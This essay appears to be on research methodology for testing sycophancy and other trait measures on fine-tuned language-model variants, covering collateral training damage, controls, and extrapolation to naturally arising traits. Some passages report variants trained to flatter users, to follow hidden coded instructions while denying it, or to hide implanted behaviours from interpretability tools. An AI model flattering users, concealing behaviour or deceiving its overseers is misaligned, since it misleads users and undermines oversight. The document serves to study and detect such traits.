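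Mixing other data into the training set is a less reliable solution. Minder and colleagues recommend it for reducing traces in the activations. Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 training documents about false facts greatly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of both, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the training topic. In Llama 3.2 1B, however, adding the 4,000 texts also made the model learn the false facts less well.

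Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to. Mixing made the medical variants' reasoning easier to distinguish from the origin model's in all six comparisons, because the variants copied the style of the added conversations. One chat dataset contained many bullet points, and 11.1 percent of the variants' maths solutions used them, compared with 1.5 percent of the origin model's. The medical variants already had almost no activation traces, so mixing could only increase them. Mixing also failed to remove the traces from OLMo variants trained on documents about baking cakes.

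The two recommendations concern different kinds of added data, but web text isn't necessarily safer. In a small sample of Pando adapters trained with added web text, chat quality was about 37 percent below the origin model's. Responses written by the origin model would probably be better, since they already have its style.

Merging a variant back towards its origin model needs no extra data:

W = (1 − q)·W₀ + q·W_trained

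For an adapter, merging at a given q is the same as setting the adapter scale s to q. In one variant with the age bias, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before. As q was lowered over its full range, medical accuracy rose from .82 to .97 of the origin model's, but at 0.6 and below the bias was too weak to meet the researchers' standard. Merging therefore works best when training has gone further than the trait requires. On average, merging improved only slightly on DPO alone, and for the race bias it gave slightly lower medical accuracy.

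A researcher who creates mild, moderate and strong variants by scaling one adapter will usually strengthen the side effects along with the trait. Any method that responds to those side effects will then appear to follow the trait.

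## How do collateral changes create or hide correlations between methods?

Philosophers of causation call an intervention "fat-handed" if it changes several variables at once. Fine-tuning is fat-handed if it makes a model more sycophantic and also worse at following instructions. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that most interventions in psychology are probably fat-handed too. For example, telling students that they failed a test may lower their self-esteem, but it may also make them anxious or annoyed. If the students then do badly on another task, any of these changes could be the reason. The published version, *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions* (2020), adds that measurement problems make it hard to tell how many variables an intervention changed.

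Eronen also argues that psychologists can realistically hold confounders fixed only for groups, and that findings about groups don't allow conclusions about individuals. This is less of a problem for language models, since a researcher can ask one model the same question with and without an adapter. But the adapter is still fat-handed, meaning that it changes more than the target trait, and these side effects can raise or lower the correlation between two methods.

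### A simple model of two methods

Let T be the strength of the trait in each variant and D the amount of collateral change, called damage here for short. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the variants, and for now they are unrelated. The scores from two methods are then

X₁ = a₁T + b₁D + e₁

X₂ = a₂T + b₂D + e₂

where a is how strongly a method responds to the trait, b is how strongly it responds to damage, and e is independent noise. Multiplying the two scores gives the terms a₁a₂T² and b₁b₂D², plus mixed terms such as a₁b₂TD. Across many variants, T² and D² average 1 and the mixed terms average 0. If each score has a variance of 1, the correlation is therefore

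r = a₁a₂ + b₁b₂

The first product is the agreement that a validity study is meant to measure, and the second comes from damage caused by fine-tuning, but the researcher observes only their sum.

Damage can affect questionnaire answers in simple ways. A variant that follows instructions poorly might choose the highest number for every item. *Persona Cartography* points out that a variant trained to be verbose may rarely give the single letter that a multiple-choice test requires. The same verbosity could make a judge more likely to see flattery in the variant's conversations.

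When there are several kinds of damage, each adds its own product b₁b₂ to the correlation. A side effect that changes only one method's scores lowers the correlation, because it adds variance to those scores without adding to the agreement between methods. Suppose two good methods correlate at .64, and training then leaves traces of its topic in the activations that double the variance of one method's scores. The correlation falls to .64/√2, or .45.

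### False agreement and hidden agreement

The numbers in these two examples are invented:

| Example | a₁ | b₁ | a₂ | b₂ | Correlation | Correlation with damage held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False agreement | 0 | .7 | .6 | .6 | .42 | 0 |
| Hidden agreement | .6 | .6 | .6 | −.6 | 0 | .56 |

In the first example, method 1 is a questionnaire that doesn't measure sycophancy. Damaged variants choose higher numbers on it, and the judge also scores their rambling replies as more sycophantic. The damage accounts for the entire correlation of .42 between the methods (.7 × .6), which would look like respectable convergent validity.

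In the second example, both methods measure the trait moderately well. Damage raises questionnaire scores but lowers the judge's sycophancy scores, perhaps because the judge scores a confused reply as not sycophantic. The two products, .36 and −.36, cancel out, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that at least one method is useless.

The last column of the table comes from the formula for a partial correlation:

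r with D held constant = a₁a₂ / √((1 − b₁²)(1 − b₂²))

For the second example this is .36/.64, or .56.

However, trait and damage are often related, especially when a researcher produces mild and strong variants by scaling one adapter. If T and D correlate at c, the covariance of the two scores gains the extra term c(a₁b₂ + a₂b₁). When c = 1, the false agreement in the first example rises from .42 to .64. Controlling for damage is then impossible, because variants with equal damage also have equally strong traits.

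### Pooling trained and untrained models

A study can also produce a high correlation just by putting trained and untrained models in the same sample. Suppose half the models are trained, and that the trained group scores d standard deviations higher on both measures. Within each group, the two measures are unrelated. The difference between the groups adds d²/4 to the variance of each measure and the same amount to their covariance, so the correlation is

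r = (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4)

| Difference between groups, in standard deviations | Correlation in the pooled sample |
|---|---|
| 1 | .20 |
| 2 | .50 |
| 3 | .69 |
| 4 | .80 |

If trained and untrained models differed by d = 3 on both measures, the correlation would still be .69 even if training had raised the questionnaire scores through damage and the behaviour scores through the trait. If the measures correlated at −.50 within each group, pooling the groups would still give a correlation of +.54. Most of this correlation comes from the single comparison between trained and untrained models, however many models the sample contains. The study of GPT-4.1 variants had a milder version of the problem, since much of its correlation came from the three most strongly affected models.

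A related problem arises in psychology studies that test only people with very high or very low scores. Alfred Binet, for example, in 1900 compared the 5 children he considered most intelligent in a class of 32 with the 6 he considered least intelligent. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, show that testing only the extremes makes effects easier to detect but exaggerates their standardised size. If two normally distributed measures correlate at .50, keeping only the top and bottom quarters on one of them raises the correlation to about .62. Preacher and colleagues suggest that experiments comparing two extreme levels of a manipulation may mislead in the same way. Comparing an untrained model with a very sycophantic one is an experiment of this kind.

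Extreme groups also make a test look more reliable. In a worked example of a 15-item test, Preacher and colleagues calculated a reliability of .81 for everyone and .35 within either the top or the bottom quarter, but .88 for those two quarters combined. A questionnaire could therefore seem very reliable in a sample of untrained and strongly trained models but distinguish poorly between mild and moderate sycophancy.

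Selecting people by their scores on one measure doesn't create a correlation where none exists, but pooling trained and untrained models does, because training shifts both measures. A common remedy for extreme groups is to report a regression slope, which Preacher (2015) notes stays unbiased when extreme cases are selected. In the pooled example, however, the slope is as misleading as the correlation. Researchers should calculate the relationship among the trained variants alone, at several strengths, and report the difference from untrained models separately. Intermediate strengths would also show whether questionnaire scores change only when the trait becomes extreme, which a comparison of two groups can't show.

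### Spillover into other traits

Collateral changes in other traits weaken discriminant validity. Suppose that training for sycophancy also makes models more talkative, so that the two traits correlate at .90 across the variants. Suppose also that the questionnaire and behavioural measure for each trait correlate at .60. Even if every instrument responds only to its own trait, the sycophancy questionnaire will correlate with talkative behaviour at .60 × .90, or .54. Campbell and Fiske's matrix would then show almost no discriminant validity, although nothing is wrong with the instruments. A questionnaire that measured only talkativeness could also be mistaken for a fairly good test of sycophancy.

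Small side effects are enough to cause this, because a correlation doesn't depend on the size of the changes. In the experiments by Hunter and colleagues, other traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the target. If sycophancy varies with a standard deviation of 1 across a set of variants and talkativeness follows it at .27 times that rate, their correlation is

c = .27 / √(.27² + u²)

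where u is the standard deviation of all other differences in talkativeness. In a set trained only for sycophancy, u might be .13, which gives c = .90. Adding variants trained separately to be more or less talkative could raise u to 1, and c would fall to .26. The side effect is the same size in both sets, but in the second it no longer accounts for most of the variation in talkativeness.

This only works if the additional training doesn't link the traits in the same way. *Persona Cartography* suggests that the teacher model may itself associate certain traits, in which case the association appears in every adapter's preference pairs. If a teacher's talkative answers are also always flattering, training for talkativeness will strengthen the correlation between the two traits. A researcher can check for this before training by having a judge score the training data for both traits.

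### Why fifty adapters are not fifty replications

Adapters trained from one origin model share its response biases, such as favoring the first option, and may also respond to damage in the same way. If damage makes Llama choose high numbers, a false correlation between methods could appear in all fifty Llama adapters but not in the Gemma ones. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, an article on research methods in psychology, warns that a study with a confound can replicate perfectly and still be meaningless. A correlation that appears in fifty adapters because they share a confound would be an example.

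Adapters that also share a training recipe are even less independent. Suppose a study has five recipes with ten random seeds each. If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations between seeds of the same recipe on the two measures, the effective number of variants is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ρ₂)

where n is the number of variants and m the number of seeds per recipe. If both correlations are .90, fifty variants are worth about six. The 95 percent confidence interval for an observed correlation of .50 would widen from .26 to .68 to about −.52 to .93.

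The value of .90 is an assumption, but additional seeds probably do add little. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to make variants of OLMo 2 1B believe false facts about baking cakes, then repeated the training with the data in two other orders. For almost all methods, the interpretability results barely changed with the order, and they differed far more between methods than between orders. However, the repeats covered only one behaviour, which their tools were generally poor at detecting, so larger differences between seeds might appear elsewhere.

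### What a manipulation check leaves out

Psychologists often test their manipulations less thoroughly than their questionnaires. *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology* (Chester and Lasko, 2020) examined 348 manipulations from the 2017 issues of a leading journal. Researchers had invented the vast majority for a single study without validating them beforehand, and the only support for many was that they looked plausible.

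A manipulation check for a sycophantic variant shows that T changed but does not measure D. Chester and Lasko therefore recommend also estimating a manipulation's effects on several related constructs. *Making inferential leaps* (2022) also recommends assessing how specific a manipulation is, as one of several alternatives to relying on manipulation checks.

A manipulation check can also measure the wrong thing. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* discusses experiments in which people recall an event where they lacked control. Their answers to a question about how little control they had at the time may show only that they remembered a suitable event, not that they feel powerless now. In the same way, a model trained on descriptions of itself as a flatterer could pass a self-report check by repeating those descriptions.

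### Control adapters

Subtracting a control adapter's scores from those of the trained variants corrects the average effect of training, provided the control has the same damage. It does not change the correlation between methods across variants, because every variant's score on a given method shifts by the same amount.

Control adapters are more useful when analyzed as a separate sample. A researcher could train a dozen adapters without the target trait, varying the number of training steps, the amount of data and the adapter scale so that they differ in how damaged they are. Since T hardly varies among them, any correlation between the methods must come from something else. Across the controls, the two methods would correlate at about .53 in the example of false agreement, which would be a clear warning, and at −.56 in the example of hidden agreement.

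This test fails if the controls' damage differs from that of the trait variants. A poetic variant and a control trained on plain prose may lose very different amounts of instruction-following ability, even after the same number of training steps. A control can also acquire its own disposition, as the one in *Persona Cartography* may have. Subtracting such a control would remove some of the trait's real effect along with the damage.

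### Matching the strength of the trait

Researchers can also adjust the training so that variants made with different recipes show the target behaviour equally often. If another method still gives different results for these variants, differences in the strength of the behaviour can't easily explain why.

Szablewski and colleagues matched their variants most thoroughly. They trained models to believe the false facts about cakes, to prefer Italian food or to mention submarines in military contexts. They used one set of prompts to adjust the learning rate and the amount of data, then measured the results on another set so that they wouldn't mistake a lucky score for a successful match. Almost all variants came within 6 percentage points of the reference variant for their behaviour. On average, the variants showed the behaviour where it didn't belong only 0.14 percent of the time.

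Even so, the variants differed greatly in how easily interpretability tools could identify what they had learned. One tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the correct behaviour in 41.1 percent of cases for the directly trained variants, but in only 16.3 percent for "students" that Szablewski and colleagues trained on those variants' outputs. They had tried to match the strength of each student's behaviour to its teacher's. The ranking of the training methods also changed between behaviours and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma.

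These tools look for an unknown behaviour, so their success is different from a reading along a trait direction. But the experiment shows that the training recipe can strongly affect what researchers find in the activations even when the behaviour occurs equally often. In the simple model, a recipe can change X₁ without changing T.

If every variant is matched to flatter in 60 percent of its replies, the rate of flattery no longer varies and can't correlate with anything. A study of agreement between methods therefore needs several levels of the trait, with the recipes matched at each. Szablewski and colleagues matched each behaviour at only one level and recommend using several in future work. They also acknowledge that variants with equal rates on the relevant prompts may still behave differently in other respects. A recipe that produces a trait slowly will also need more training to reach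 the same rate, which may worsen its collateral damage.

Equal rates can also hide differences in the variants' consistency. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asks models the same questions repeatedly and checks whether their answers contradict one another. It rates frontier models as highly coherent and narrowly fine-tuned variants as very incoherent. It also points out that the usual measure for such variants, the rate of misaligned responses, doesn't distinguish coherent models from incoherent ones. For example, one variant might give harmful advice on the same 40 percent of topics every time, while another might give it on any topic in 40 percent of attempts. A questionnaire could describe the first quite accurately, but its scores for the second would depend largely on chance.

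### Training with several recipes

Using several recipes for each trait helps because the recipes probably cause different kinds of damage. If questionnaire scores track sycophancy in variants trained on preference pairs, in variants trained on documents and in variants trained on another variant's outputs, a side effect of one recipe can't explain all three results. Training more seeds with a single recipe can't rule out such a side effect.

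Using several recipes doesn't help with damage that they all share, for example if all the training text comes from one teacher model or leaves out reasoning. Small changes to a recipe can also have unpredictable effects. Szablewski and colleagues mixed equal amounts of unrelated data into the training set, which is supposed to make a learned behaviour harder to detect. In eight comparisons on OLMo, the activation oracle did substantially worse in two, substantially better in two and about the same in four.

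Averaging over recipes can also be a mistake. *Well-defined interventions and causal variable choice* gives the example of total cholesterol, which includes both HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which contributes to it. Two people with the same total can therefore have different risks, and changing the total is an ambiguous intervention unless the experimenter specifies how it is changed. Two recipes can likewise produce the same overall rate of sycophancy, one mostly through praise and the other mostly through accepting false claims. Researchers should look at the results for each recipe before combining them.

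### Adjusting for measured damage

If researchers measure each variant's damage, they can hold it constant statistically. In the two invented examples, this gives the correct correlations, 0 and .56, but only because the damage scores contain no error. If half the variance in those scores is noise, the adjustment lowers the false correlation only from .42 to .27 and raises the hidden one only from 0 to .22.

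The damage score must also measure the damage that affects the two methods. One candidate is μ-decisiveness, the preference score on which almost all of Arcadia Alignment's variants did worse than their origin models. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes how to calculate it. A model makes 12,500 choices between pairs drawn from 500 items, in random order, and researchers fit a utility μ to each item. The predicted probability that the model prefers x to y is

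P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The score is the average of |2P − 1| over all 124,750 possible pairs. If two utilities differ by 1, P is .76 and the pair contributes .52. If they are equal, P is .50 and it contributes 0.

A low score can therefore mean that a model is indifferent rather than self-contradictory. A preference for whichever option comes first also lowers the score. That preference would affect a forced-choice questionnaire but might not affect conversations. The method in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* avoids some of this ambiguity by letting a model say that it has no preference or finds the question unclear. If the model says so every time, its answers count as consistent. Neither score would detect a trace of the training topic in the activations, so a study that uses internal readings needs to measure that separately.

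Adjusting for damage can also remove real agreement between methods. Suppose two methods respond only to the trait and correlate at .64, while damage correlates with the trait at .90 but affects neither method. Holding damage constant would lower the methods' correlation to .25. Adjustment also removes real agreement if the supposed damage is part of the trait. For example, ignoring precise instructions may be part of a model's poetic style, in which case adjusting a measure of that style for instruction-following would remove some of what it is meant to measure.

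Researchers should therefore reduce the damage during training rather than rely on adjusting for it afterwards. Wang, Bau and Wallace likewise recommend training variants against several criteria at once instead of only the target behaviour. A researcher could also weaken the correlation between trait and damage by including variants with a strong trait and little damage, and control adapters with a lot of damage.

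### Subtracting a suppressor from an amplifier

The last remedy uses the same logic as reverse-keyed questionnaire items. An amplifier and a suppressor should change the trait in opposite directions, while much of their damage should be the same. If their trait effects are t and −t and their damage effects are d₁ and d₂, then

(amplifier − suppressor) / 2 = t + (d₁ − d₂)/2

Suppose an amplifier raises a questionnaire score by 0.9 points, of which 0.6 comes from the trait and 0.3 from damage. The suppressor lowers it by 0.6 through the trait and raises it by 0.3 through damage, for a total change of −0.3. Half the difference between the two changes is the trait effect, 0.6, and their average is the shared damage, 0.3.

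If the suppressor causes no damage, its score changes by −0.6 and the same calculation gives 0.75, which is too high. The damage could easily be unequal. If a model rarely flatters, training it to flatter changes more of its replies than training it not to. In the opening flattery example, the origin model gave sycophantic replies 12 percent of the time, so a suppressor could lower that rate by at most 12 percentage points, while the amplifier raised it by 59.

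Spillover also remains if it reverses along with the trait. If the amplifier makes a model more talkative and the suppressor makes it less talkative, subtraction keeps the whole effect. Inverting the amplifier instead of training a separate suppressor is risky for the same reason. To the extent that an adapter's effects are proportional to its scale, a negative scale reverses the side effects too, so they don't cancel. Subtraction would remove only the effects that depend on the size of the weight change regardless of its sign.

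To study agreement between methods, the researcher would calculate this contrast for each method in every pair of adapters and then correlate the contrasts across pairs. Each pair provides only one data point, so the researcher would need many pairs that differ in strength and recipe.

### A combined design

A fairly complete study could use three origin models from different developers and two traits, such as praising users and talkativeness. Training an amplifier and a suppressor for each origin model and trait with each of three recipes would take 36 runs. Adding one control for each combination of origin model and recipe would bring the total to 45. Each adapter would run at three scales, chosen so that the recipes match as closely as possible at each strength. To measure strength, human raters would judge conversations on new topics without knowing which model wrote the replies. With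 the three unmodified models, this gives 138 models to test.

The researchers would give every model the questionnaires, in separate sessions from the test conversations, and take activation readings. They would also measure each model's instruction-following, consistency and traces of the training topic. They would train a few controls for much longer than necessary, so that some models have a lot of damage but no added trait.

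The analysis would start with the controls. If the questionnaire and the judged behaviour correlate among the controls, the researchers would need to find out why before interpreting any other result. They would then measure the correlation between the two methods among the trained variants, separately for each origin model and recipe, with and without adjustment for damage. If the adjustment changes the correlation a lot, the conclusion depends on how well they measured the damage. Comparing amplifiers with suppressors would provide a check that doesn't require a damage score.

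For a claim about language models in general, the sample size is closer to three than to 138. If the questionnaire works in variants of two origin models but not the third, the researchers should report that instead of an average.

A group limited to ten training runs could use one origin model, both traits and two recipes, with an amplifier and a suppressor for each combination and one control per recipe. It couldn't draw conclusions about other origin models and would have too few pairs for a useful correlation between contrasts. It could still detect a questionnaire whose scores change with talkativeness when they should change with praise, or rise just as much in the controls.

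## Do trained-in traits resemble those that arise in ordinary training?

Researchers can test a questionnaire on fine-tuned variants that no developer would release. But they need stronger assumptions to use those variants to learn about naturally arising traits, which emerge from a developer's usual training without anyone aiming for them.

The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025. It made the model flatter users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI blamed the change partly on a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, and training makes highly rated replies more common, so the model could learn to flatter even though nobody had written examples of flattery for it to copy.

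A fine-tuned variant that flatters people could resemble a model that picked up flattery in ordinary training in three ways. It would behave similarly if it flattered people in the same situations and about as often. It would share a mechanism if similar processes inside the network produced the flattery. To have acquired the trait in the same way, it would have to learn flattery as a by-product of being rewarded for something else.

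Two models can be alike in behavior, mechanism or training history without being alike in all three. Suppose a variant trained on thousands of compliments flatters users as often as a model trained on user ratings. The variant may have learned to praise whatever it sees, while the other model learned to give users what they seem to want. If a user then asks for a brutal review of a good poem, the variant would still praise it, but the other model might invent faults. Models with different training histories can also share a mechanism. Training GPT-4o on bad advice in quite different domains strengthened the same "toxic persona" feature. Models with the same history can also behave differently. Africa and Mani's 20 arithmetic problems made some models far more sycophantic than others.

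### Seven ways to train the same behaviour

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the way a model learns a behaviour affects what researchers can find in its activations. Their 61 variants of OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B each have one of three harmless behaviours, involving cakes, Italian food or submarines. Forty-two variants cover every combination of the three behaviours, the two models and seven training methods. The other 19 repeat part of the training with the data in a different order or from a different source.

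Six of the methods fine-tune a finished model on preference pairs, demonstrations or synthetic documents, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, is closer to ordinary training. OLMo's training data are public, so the researchers could repeat the DPO stage of its original post-training with less than 2.5 percent of the data changed or added. For Italian food, a language model rewrote the preferred answers to existing questions about food. For submarines, the researchers added military questions from another dataset and rewrote the preferred answers. For cakes, they generated entirely new pairs. They wanted to approximate how the original data would have looked if they had always included the behaviour.

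The table shows how often, in percent, the OLMo variants displayed each behaviour in relevant contexts. It leaves out two submarine variants trained on documents, because a language model could partly guess their behaviour from samples of their output alone.

| Behaviour | Original OLMo | Integrated DPO | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts about cakes | 3.2 | 30.6 | 23.4 to 30.6 |
| Italian food | 3.0 | 11.5 | 9.2 to 14.5 |
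| Submarines | 20.7 | 80.5 | 74.9 to 77.5 |

Although the methods produced similar rates of behaviour, the hidden behaviour was usually harder to identify in the integrated variants. For every behaviour and both origin models, these variants had essentially the lowest or second-lowest score on two tools. One was the activation oracle. The other adds the difference between a variant's activations and its origin model's to the variant as it writes, and a language model then guesses the hidden behaviour from the text. The logit lens did not show the same pattern for Italian food. The Jacobian lens, a related tool that corrects for how representations change between layers, gave results similar to the logit lens. Sparse autoencoders produced too little valid signal to include in the main comparison.

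The researchers also trained 96 students on transcripts from other models, called teachers. The teachers were variants made with each of the seven methods, plus models that showed the behaviour only because of a prompt. Each student had a different origin model from its teacher, to guard against subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits through hidden patterns in the output of a closely related model. The next table gives the activation oracle's average success.

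| Variants | Behaviour correctly identified (%) |
|---|---|
| All directly trained variants | 41.1 |
| Integrated DPO variants | 10.8 |
| Students of teachers trained on demonstrations | 28.9 |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7 |
| Students of teachers fine-tuned with DPO | 6.0 |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 4.8 |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary variants may be easy to read partly because their training text has an unnatural style. A student learns from its teacher's normal way of answering, so it doesn't inherit the unnatural style. They recommend students of DPO-trained teachers as a less resource-intensive substitute for integrated training when researchers need hard test cases.

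That is reasonable for testing tools, but a variant that is hard to read is not necessarily natural. The integrated variants learned their behaviour during a reconstruction of OLMo's original training, and the students learned theirs by copying a model with another architecture, yet both were hard to read. A tool that fails on both a variant and an ordinary sycophantic model may fail for a different reason in each case.

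Adding unrelated data is also an unreliable way to imitate ordinary training. It lowered the activation oracle's success rate by an average of 17.4 percentage points when the student's teacher was trained on demonstrations, but raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher was trained on documents.

All the tools worked best when they could compare a variant with the model it came from. The activation oracle's performance varied greatly across the Italian-food variants when it had this comparison, but was about the same for all of them without it. This may explain part of the result for integrated DPO. An integrated variant went through a full stage of post-training, so comparing it with the model before that stage also reveals everything else the stage taught. Naturally arising traits pose a similar problem. A developer can compare checkpoints from before and after its model became sycophantic,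 but an outside researcher often has no version of the model without the trait.

The study includes no natural traits, so it provides only indirect evidence about them. Both origin models have only about a billion parameters, and all three behaviours are harmless, tied to one subject, and much narrower than sycophancy. Integrated DPO changed only one stage of post-training. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours learned in earlier stages to be harder to detect, but they haven't tested this. For Gemma, they ran OLMo's DPO stage on the finished model, so those variants were not integrated into Gemma's own training.

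### Traits as a by-product of reading

Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, looked for personality changes that they had not directly trained for. They continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on eleven collections of text, including court opinions, classic literature, biomedical papers and a mixture of company emails and online discussions. They trained each variant on about 68.6 million tokens, using only next-token prediction, and then gave the variants a Big Five questionnaire with about 1,000 items.

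| Trait | Original Llama | Range across the eleven variants |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.13 | 2.77 to 3.27 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 2.93 to 3.46 |
| Extraversion | 3.33 | 2.91 to 3.16 |
| Agreeableness | 3.07 | 2.86 to 3.14 |
| Neuroticism | 3.14 | 2.75 to 3.15 |

The three researchers conclude that exposure to different domains gives models stable personality profiles. Such exposure is a more natural way to acquire traits than the training used for most variants, but the scores are weak evidence that the models have traits at all. Every score is close to 3, the middle of the scale. A model that chose among the five answers at random would also average 3, with a standard deviation of 1.41, and the original Llama's standard deviations ranged from 1.32 to 1.44. The scores alone therefore can't rule out that Llama answered randomly.

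Many of the differences are also small enough to be noise. If the items are divided evenly among the traits, each score rests on about 200 answers and has a standard error of about .09, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about .13. The changes in agreeableness are mostly too small to interpret. Extraversion fell in all eleven variants, by an average of .30, which is harder to dismiss as noise. But all eleven comparisons use the same score for the original model, so if that score was too high by chance, every variant would seem less extraverted. Continued pretraining in general could also lower extraversion in every variant. To check, the researchers would need a control model trained on the same amount of mixed text.

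The paper also claims that features of the text cause the traits, such as imperative sentences increasing extraversion. Its tables don't support this. The mathematical texts had the most imperatives, but the variant trained on them was less extraverted than the original Llama. Across the eleven variants, the correlation between imperatives and extraversion, calculated from the published figures, is −.32. Even a correlation in the expected direction would be weak evidence of causation, because there are only eleven collections and they also differ in topic, vocabulary and sentence length.

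As in studies of deliberately trained variants, the training had side effects. All eleven variants scored lower than the original model on the science and technology part of MMLU. The study measured personality only by questionnaire, so it doesn't show whether a variant trained on legal opinions behaves differently in conversation.

The GPT-4o update is a much clearer case of a trait arising as a by-product of training, because the model's increased flattery was obvious in ordinary use. Outside researchers can't examine its weights or repeat its training. But they could imitate how it acquired the trait by training a model they can access on similar user ratings, and then test whether that model's flattery depends on what each user seems to want.

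### Can a variant help find the trait in other models?

If a researcher computes a trait direction from a sycophantic variant and uses it to look for sycophancy in released models, the direction has to detect a trait that arose in another way. Few experiments have come close to testing whether it can. Weckauff and colleagues found that probes trained on one harmful variant worked on others, but researchers had deliberately trained all of those variants on harmful data.

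*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* took an "evil" direction from a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-20b and used it to steer the unmodified model rather than to detect the trait. The steered model's average evil score reached as high as 62 out of 100. This shows that the direction can influence the original model, but not that a high reading along it would reveal a model that had become malicious on its own. The researchers also did not compare the direction with random directions of the same length.

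A direction taken from a variant can fail as a detector because it also contains traces of the training. Suppose that fine-tuning moves a variant's activations by 3 units along the true sycophancy direction and by 4 units along an unrelated direction left by the training recipe. If the two are at right angles, the total change is 5 units long, and a researcher who derives the trait direction from this change gets

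v = (3/5, 4/5)

where the first number is the part due to sycophancy and the second the part due to the recipe. The table shows what a reading along v would give for three models.

| Model | Change in activations | Reading along v |
|---|---|---|
| Trained variant | (3, 4) | 5.0 |
| Control adapter made with the same recipe | (0, 4) | 3.2 |
| Model with equally strong natural sycophancy | (3, 0) | 1.8 |

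The control is not sycophantic but gets a higher reading than the naturally sycophantic model. A threshold halfway between zero and the variant's reading would wrongly flag the control and miss the naturally sycophantic model.

Computing the direction as the variant minus the control would solve the problem in this example, because (3, 4) − (0, 4) = (3, 0), which has only a sycophancy component. In practice, the control's side effects may not match the variant's. Researchers could also combine variants made with several recipes, since their unrelated components should partly cancel out.

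OLMo would suit a direct test because its training pipeline is public. Researchers could look for an unintended rise in sycophancy between two successive checkpoints, then train a variant of the earlier checkpoint to flatter as often as the later one. They could then check whether a direction derived from the variant detects the natural change, and vice versa. If only one of the two checks succeeded, the two forms of sycophancy would probably share only part of their mechanism. The comparison should treat praise and factual capitulation separately, because a difference in the mix of these behaviours could otherwise look like a difference in mechanism.

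### Does an implanted trait survive further training?

A trait that arises early in a developer's training appears in the released model only if it persists through all the later stages. Researchers usually implant traits at the very end, with no further training to show how durable they are.

Further training easily weakens or removes some implanted behaviours. Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to follow instructions hidden in a coded part of the prompt, and to deny that it did so. It followed about 82 percent of these instructions, but only about 8 percent after further training on 500 ordinary instruction examples. A variant trained on synthetic documents to flatter users did so in 22 of 25 conversations, but in none after it was trained to admit factual errors. Training on generic instruction data had a very similar effect. A false belief about an Olympic result, implanted in another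 model, lasted somewhat better. The model expressed it in 77 percent of its answers before further training and in 29 percent afterwards.

These losses might overstate how fragile the behaviours are. The models being trained had not written the added examples, so learning to imitate the examples' style may have required large changes to the weights. Training on the model's own answers would be a gentler test. The effect also depends on what the further training rewards. When Africa and Mani trained sycophantic variants to be more consistent, some became more sycophantic.

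Fragility doesn't clearly distinguish implanted traits from those that developers produce. Censorship in some Chinese models also seems fragile, since generic fine-tuning reduced it about as much as training designed to make the models honest. Developers presumably train this censorship on purpose, so it doesn't arise naturally, but it does come from commercial training. To find out whether natural sycophancy is more durable than implanted sycophancy, researchers would have to start with an ordinary model and a trained variant that flatter at similar rates, then give both the same additional training.

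An implanted trait that disappears easily can mislead a study of interventions. If researchers train a deceptive variant with a method meant to make models honest, and the deception disappears, the method may have worked, or any extra training may have been enough to remove a fragile trait. Training another copy of the variant for just as long on unrelated data would help distinguish the two explanations.

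### What justifies extrapolation in biology?

Biologists have a similar problem when they draw conclusions about people from mice or fruit flies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes several competing accounts of what justifies such inferences. According to Ankeny and Leonelli, a model organism has a representational target (the phenomenon it stands for) and a representational scope (the range of organisms to which the results apply). For a Llama variant trained to flatter users, the target might be praise of poor work, and the scope might be other chat models of similar size. Researchers who specify only the behaviour leave open which models their results apply to.

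Sartori (2023), in *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, argues that model organisms represent other organisms the way scientific models represent their targets. He says this requires a key, a rule that translates a property of the model into a property of the target, as a map's scale converts centimetres into kilometres. A broad key is a general assumption, such as that fine-tuned variants work much like other language models. A local key connects specific properties, for example by stating that a certain activation direction separates flattery from honest praise in both the variant and the target. Only local keys can support a claim that the model is accurate, so success with one trait does not justify trusting variants in general.

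Levy and Currie regard experimental organisms as specimens from a larger population, not as analogues of theoretical models. They think background knowledge, for instance about common ancestry or mechanisms that evolution has preserved, justifies extrapolating from the specimen to the population. The case for common ancestry is unusually strong for a trained variant, since nearly everything in it comes from its origin model. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ancestry is harder to rely on when the organism and its target have different environmental histories. In a language model, the counterpart of environmental history is training, and a variant trained to be sycophantic has a different training history from a model that became sycophantic through ordinary training.

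Prieto and Fabregas Tejeda take an intermediate position, arguing that an organism isn't itself a model but can carry one. Researchers select certain parts or processes of the organism and build a model of the phenomenon from them. By this reasoning, a language model variant could support a good model of how agreement with false claims spreads between topics without helping to explain why language models compliment users. Damage to the variant's instruction-following would matter only if it affected the processes the researchers had selected.

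Biomedical researchers often use animals as surrogates because the animals have the right symptoms, even if the causes differ or are unknown. For complex disorders such as schizophrenia, they may study a narrower trait that they can measure in several species, such as poor working memory. A variant trained on compliments is a surrogate of this kind, since it flatters users without the training history that produced flattery in a model like GPT-4o. It could be suitable for studying how flattery affects users, which depends mainly on what the model writes, but not for studying whether user ratings cause flattery.

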